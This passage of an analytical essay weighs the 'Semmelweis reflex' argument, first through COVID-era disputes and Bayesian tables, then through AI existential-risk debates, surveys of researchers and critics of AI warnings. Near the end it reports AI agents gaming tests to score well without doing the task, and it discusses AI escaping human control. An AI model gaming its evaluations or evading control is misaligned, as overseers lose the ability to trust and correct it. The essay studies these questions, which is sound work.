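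The comparison also fails on the evidence. By 1849 Semmelweis's supporters had a full year of results and a second clinic to compare them with, whereas the Great Barrington Declaration predicted what a policy would do. Some of its defenders made the comparison before the outcome was known. Gorski reports that Barry Brownstein likened Gupta to Semmelweis in November 2020, a month after the declaration appeared.

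Gorski accepts that the reflex can be real and suggests a better example from the same pandemic. Health authorities long insisted that COVID-19 spread mainly in large droplets, which do not travel far, despite growing evidence that it also spread in tiny particles that drift through the air. The World Health Organization did not officially recognise airborne spread until December 2021.

*What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* compares this delay to the cases of Semmelweis and John Snow, the London doctor who argued in 1854 that contaminated water spread cholera. The Board of Health replied that it saw "no reason to adopt this belief". Its reluctance was partly fair, because the outbreak was already fading when the authorities disabled the water pump Snow suspected. But sanitary reformers also had a motive to reject Snow's explanation. They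 believed that miasma, or bad air from filth, caused disease, and they had led the building of sewers that carried the filth into the Thames.

During the pandemic, experts thus resisted one claim that was right and another whose main prediction was wrong. Supporters of either could compare themselves to Semmelweis, so the comparison didn't help people judge which claim was right.

### How much rejection says about a claim

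A calculation with invented numbers shows how rejection by experts changes the chance that a claim is right. Suppose that outsiders make 1,000 unorthodox claims, of which 20 are right, and that experts are badly flawed judges who reject half of the right claims and 95% of the wrong ones.

| Invented example | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 2% |
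| Claims experts reject | 10 | 931 | 941 | about 1% |
| Claims experts accept | 10 | 49 | 59 | about 17% |

A claim had a 2% chance of being right before the experts judged it, and has about a 1% chance (10 ÷ 941) after they reject it. Their rejection is therefore evidence against a claim, even though they reject ten correct claims, any of which could become another Semmelweis story.

Other numbers would change the size of the drop, but rejection makes a claim more likely to be right only if experts reject right claims more often than wrong ones. Even if they rejected all 20 of the right claims in this example, 20 of the 951 rejected claims would be right, or 2.1%, which is almost the same as the share among all the claims. The Semmelweis story is evidence that experts sometimes reject a right claim, but it doesn't show how many wrong ones they reject.

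The gambit seems stronger than this because people remember vindicated outsiders more than mistaken ones. Suppose all ten of the rejected claims that were right become famous, while people remember only five of the 931 that were wrong. Two thirds of the remembered claims would then be right (10 ÷ 15). Someone reasoning from those cases would give a rejected claim a 67% chance of being right, when the actual chance was about 1%.

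Livingston grants in a footnote that there are "innumerable" cases of outsiders whose ideas deserved to fail. He gives one example, the "liberation procedure", a vein operation for multiple sclerosis. The main text of his essay lists only cases he thinks the outsiders won. Gorski says the vast majority of unorthodox ideas fail because they are wrong, which is very likely true, but he does not count the failures either.

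Some correct claims also disappear unnoticed. In Next Big Idea Club's *The Greatest “I Told You So” Moments in History*, Matt Kaplan, who has written a book about scientists punished for being right, recalls that some researchers he talked to during the pandemic asked him not to share their ideas because a supervisor would not accept them or other people might laugh. Experts may therefore miss more good ideas than the famous cases suggest. This is a good reason to make dissent safer, but it does not make any particular rejected claim likely to be true.

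Strong evidence for a particular claim can overcome these poor odds. Suppose a trial of one of the 941 rejected claims gives a result that is 100 times as likely if the claim is right as if it is wrong. Before the trial, the odds that the claim was right were 10 to 931. They are now 1,000 to 931, a chance of about 52%. Semmelweis's figures for 1848 were evidence of this kind for handwashing, and his colleagues should have given them much more weight than the fact that most obstetricians disagreed with him.

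### When a rejected claim deserves a test

A claim with a 1% chance of being right can still be worth acting on. In the invented example, someone who tested all 941 rejected claims would run about 94 tests for each right claim found. The testing is worthwhile if a right claim is worth more than the cost of 94 tests. Chlorine washing would easily have met that standard. Even with a 1% chance of working, it could be expected to save about three lives a year in a clinic like Semmelweis's, and its drawbacks were the expense of some chlorinated lime and sore hands.

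This is the best use of the story, and some recent writers keep to it. *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?* (2026) discusses how astronomers should respond when an object from outside the solar system behaves oddly. It cites Semmelweis, but adds that historical cases "do not prove that any present anomaly is a technosignature" (a sign of alien technology). It concludes only that clear procedures may help researchers collect important evidence before it is lost. Extra observations take telescope time, but astronomers cannot make them once the object has gone.

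The Great Barrington Declaration's proposal was much riskier to try. If the declaration was wrong about immunity or about protecting the vulnerable, people would die who might otherwise have had a vaccine within months, and reversing the policy could not undo those deaths. Keeping restrictions also did serious harm, so a low chance of success alone could not settle whether to try the proposal. But parts of it could be tested on a smaller scale. A health authority could reopen the schools in one district and compare infections with those in a similar district where schools stayed shut, which would have been much closer to what Semmelweis did in the First Clinic.

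## Whether the parallel holds for warnings about AI

Some AI researchers warn of existential risk from AI, meaning that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who think other experts dismiss this warning too easily could compare those experts to Semmelweis's critics, but very few seem to have made the comparison explicitly. One online commenter mentioned researching the Semmelweis reflex and knowledge that people find unbearable, with AI as one of the threats, but did not argue that the two cases were alike. Better-known writers make much the same argument with other precedents.

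### The argument without Semmelweis

In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Yampolskiy likens doubts about AI risk to climate change denial, which delayed government action. He also cites the tobacco companies that assured the public cigarettes were safe. In his view, AI researchers have a similar conflict of interest, because their careers, funding and stock options depend on AI development continuing unobstructed.

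The climate comparison works only if there is a scientific consensus for sceptics to deny. Yampolskiy finds one mainly among AI safety researchers, many of whom chose their field because they take the danger seriously. He says the agreement extends further and points to open letters with thousands of signatures, but a letter doesn't show how many people declined to sign. He also discounts AI researchers who don't study safety, since an expert on cement may know little about where to put emergency exits. That is fair up to a point, but counting only safety researchers as experts makes it almost certain that the experts will agree the risk is real.

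Yampolskiy concedes that the evidence is weaker for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), because nobody can test a system that does not yet exist. He therefore calls doubt about it scepticism rather than denial. Most warnings of extinction concern such future systems, so his concession applies to much of the debate.

The philosopher Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, has a stronger argument, because it works even if the warning is probably wrong. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this rule when they treat many false alarms as possible heart attacks, because missing a real one is far worse. Anyone who wants to set aside the risk of extinction must therefore show that their chance of being wrong is tiny, not just that they are probably right. Price suggests a crude upper limit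 of 1 in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight. He was replying to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed "fearmongering narratives", and he doubts that its editors had the expertise to be so certain.

Price's precedent is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price admits that the comparison is imperfect. The engineers had designed the system they warned about, whereas in 2023 nobody had built the AI that the warnings were about.

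One objection to Price's rule is that it would let anyone block any project by claiming that it has a minute chance of causing an enormous disaster. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging". Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from minute, but this answers the objection only if those estimates are at least somewhat reliable. The rule also leaves open which precautions to take once we have decided to take a danger seriously.

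AI Impacts' *Alexander Fleming antibiotic resistance and relevant lessons for the mitigation of risk* (2023) uses a medical precedent that fits AI better than Semmelweis does. Fleming, who discovered penicillin, ended his 1945 Nobel lecture by warning that people would one day be able to buy the drug in shops and would breed resistant microbes by taking too little. He was a celebrated expert predicting harm from a product of his own field. But microbes had already become resistant in the laboratory, so his forecast had experimental support.

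### Whether experts dismiss the risk

Semmelweis was a junior doctor whose superior opposed him, whereas the people now warning about AI include some of the most senior in the field, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described in September 2026. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accusing the leading developers of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI pursue the goals people intend, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control.

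Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, has put the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. Both men have standing and an audience, so any resistance to their warnings must have another cause.

The comparison fitted better in earlier years. Yampolskiy quotes a 2009 panel of the main American society for AI research as sceptical that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. In the memoir *Diary of a Doomer*, a safety researcher recalls colleagues who moved from open mockery to polite respect, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng's remark that the worry was "like worrying about overpopulation on Mars".

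In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) measured opinion more systematically. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI and their familiarity with several technical terms. They then read a short article and rated the statements again.

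| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Human-beating AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% |

Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both of the first two statements. They thought both that people exaggerate the risk and that researchers should still worry about it. Such people are hard to describe as dismissing the warning.

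Many respondents did not know the basic ideas of AI safety. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests. For instrumental convergence the figure was 63%. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but that figure counts only the people who knew it well or fairly well.)

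Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but the evidence is thin. People who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. It is also unclear which causes which, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Respondents' views changed little after they read one of three warnings about technology, and chance could explain the change. The reading took less than five minutes, so this is a weak test, but it doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they heard the arguments.

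The sample may also be unrepresentative. About nine in ten of the people contacted did not answer, and those already interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply, so the result could have been very different if everyone had answered. Safety researchers made up 9% of respondents, and most of them came from the fellowship that funded the survey. They don't explain the main result, because even if all of them agreed that researchers should be concerned, about three quarters of the other respondents must have agreed too. Opinion has probably also shifted since the survey, because AI has advanced so quickly.

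Larger surveys have a similar problem. In one by AI Impacts, half of the respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the society that convened the 2009 panel, was among about 20,000 researchers invited but declined because he thought many questions were written from the perspective of people who already believed in the danger. Both surveys may therefore overstate how worried experts are, but neither supports the claim that the field as a whole refuses to consider the risk.

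### Deaths counted and deaths foreseen

Semmelweis's critics could compare deaths before and after handwashing began, but nobody can make that comparison for human extinction. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* concludes that we should dismiss long-range forecasts made with low confidence and concentrate on harms we can observe today. The paper is right that a group of experts can share a bias, but its conclusion goes too far. Low confidence in a forecast means the true risk could be higher or lower, and we cannot wait to observe an extinction before acting to prevent it.

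Present systems provide some evidence for the warnings. Axios reported that leading AI models improved greatly in autonomy, hacking and the ability to speed up AI research in the year to September 2026. A system would need abilities like these to escape human control. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, also sometimes find ways to score well on tests without doing the task as intended.

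In Field's survey, 37% of respondents believed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. An AI gaming a test is slight evidence against that belief, but it may only be pursuing the score it was trained to raise. Neither the new abilities nor the cheating shows that more capable systems could permanently escape human control, let alone kill everyone. Semmelweis counted the deaths he was trying to prevent, while this evidence concerns possible early steps towards a disaster.

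Nobody could fully explain the mechanism in either case. Semmelweis could not say how a trace of matter under a fingernail killed a woman, and people who fear AI disagree about how it would cause a catastrophe. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that many people mistakenly dismiss the whole risk because they find it implausible that a superintelligent AI would turn against humanity. He thinks the basic danger is the power such AI would give whoever used it, partly by making dangerous technologies easier to create. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Newport rejects the prospect of superintelligence altogether but still wants outside intervention, because he thinks the companies pursuing it run reckless experiments.

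As in Vienna, people can doubt the theory and still support precautions, but uncertainty about the mechanism is a bigger problem for AI policy than it was for handwashing. Chlorine washing worked whether the poison was decaying matter or bacteria, while the right precaution against AI may depend on which theory is true. Alignment research should reduce the danger if it comes from an AI that escapes control, but could increase it if it comes from the power that AI gives to people. Nielsen believes that much of this research is speeding up progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

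### Washing hands and slowing down AI

Chlorine washing was cheap to try and easy to stop. Some precautions against AI are nearly as easy to defend. Independent tests of new models and better monitoring of AI agents take money and time, but they are useful even if AI poses no risk of extinction. A long halt in development is much harder to defend, because it would delay medical and economic benefits and need the agreement of rival companies and countries. Bernie Sanders, an American senator, has proposed a ban on superintelligence. People could lift the ban later, but they could not recover the benefits lost in the meantime.

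It would also be hard to tell whether such a measure had worked, whereas Semmelweis saw deaths fall within weeks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people and that some restriction cuts this to 0.9%. The restriction would save 8 million lives on average (8 billion × 0.1%), which would justify a very large expense. But nobody could measure a cut that small. If governments imposed the restriction and no catastrophe followed, they would see the same result as if there had never been any danger.

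The strongest reason for caution about AI also has no parallel in the Vienna story. The medical profession eventually changed its mind about handwashing, but nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. Some people hope that a smaller disaster will come first and persuade governments to act. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this hope a fantasy and cites the poor handling of COVID-19, which came after years of warnings about lax laboratory safety. The pandemic is mixed evidence, because governments that had prepared badly still took drastic measures within weeks once people were dying. It does suggest that a smaller disaster might prompt a hasty response instead of a good one.

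Price's rule therefore strongly supports research, testing and contingency plans, where a false alarm does little harm. A long ban needs further evidence that it would reduce the danger and would not let less careful developers take the lead.

### Who gains from the warning

Semmelweis's explanation made his colleagues responsible for their patients' deaths. Lynøe and colleagues contrast him with the British surgeon Joseph Lister, whose later antiseptic machine treated the air. The machine suited believers in miasma and drew attention away from the doctors' responsibility.

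AI companies, unlike those doctors, often announce that their own work is dangerous. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that they do so out of self-interest in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. Tobacco companies called for more research to cast doubt on present harm, and the nuclear industry always played down the risk of accidents. He argues that AI executives talk about future catastrophe to distract politicians from discrimination, deepfakes and other present problems, and to suggest that only the executives can control what they build.

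Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in training new language models, but according to Kayser-Bril none of them paused. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning of extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and praised the industry's voluntary rules. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

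This sequence is consistent with a deliberate strategy but does not establish one. The fear also predates the companies' supposed motive for spreading it, since the 2009 panel was responding to warnings about loss of control before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Self-interest explains some people's warnings better than others'. Critics called Hubinger's statement marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, but Coxon had given up his job at Anthropic.

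Yampolskiy thinks the industry profits by denying the danger, while Kayser-Bril thinks it profits by advertising it. Both can be right, since a company can call AI dangerous in general while resisting rules that would cost it money, so motives are a poor guide to whether the warning is true. It is more useful to ask whether the companies will let outsiders test their systems and publish the results, as an independent commission could have examined the figures in Vienna.

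### The record of false alarms

Sceptics of AI warnings also use a historical analogy. The investor Sarah Guo has said that people once expected everything from trains to electricity to end the world. In Victorian Britain, doctors speculated that the speed and jolting of trains could injure the brain and cause "railway madness", and newspapers warned of violent lunatics in the carriages, but these were fears about individual passengers. Ben Landau-Taylor, who is himself sceptical of predictions of doom, dates the first popular fear that technology would destroy civilization to the years after the First World War in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026).

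Landau-Taylor's own examples are closer to the AI case. In the 1930s the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that bombing would wipe out European civilization in the next war. Bombing did burn cities in that war, but civilization survived. In 1968 the zoologist Paul Ehrlich popularized the idea that overpopulation would bring mass starvation in the 1970s. Landau-Taylor argues that such scares usually begin with a sound argument that some disaster is possible and then leap to the claim that it will happen soon. He says people wait twenty or thirty years and then lose interest.

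Landau-Taylor is especially scornful of numerical forecasts about AI, which he thinks present a shared feeling as mathematics. This is a serious challenge to Price, whose answer to Pascal's mugging relied on experts' estimates. Axios also notes that inside a laboratory, "a 10% risk" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Landau-Taylor gives good reasons not to trust the figure, but the true risk could still be 10% or more, and he gives no reason to think it is anywhere near as low as 1 in 10 million.

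His list also has a flaw much like the one in lists of vindicated outsiders. If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it, so every such prediction on record has either failed or not yet come due. The record is more informative about lesser disasters, such as famine or the collapse of civilization, because people would have survived to write about them. Some of the predictions also remain untested. Forecasts of nuclear winter, for example, describe the effects of a large nuclear war, which has never happened.

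Other dangers receded because people acted on the warnings. Palladium's essay counts industrial pollution among the failed predictions of apocalypse, but it reports that most wealthy countries required cleaner technology during the 1970s and that industry replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Landau-Taylor accepts that each new prediction should be judged on its technical merits, and he asks for an argument that leaves out no critical step. For AI, the step that most needs evidence is the one from systems that game their tests to systems that people can no longer stop.
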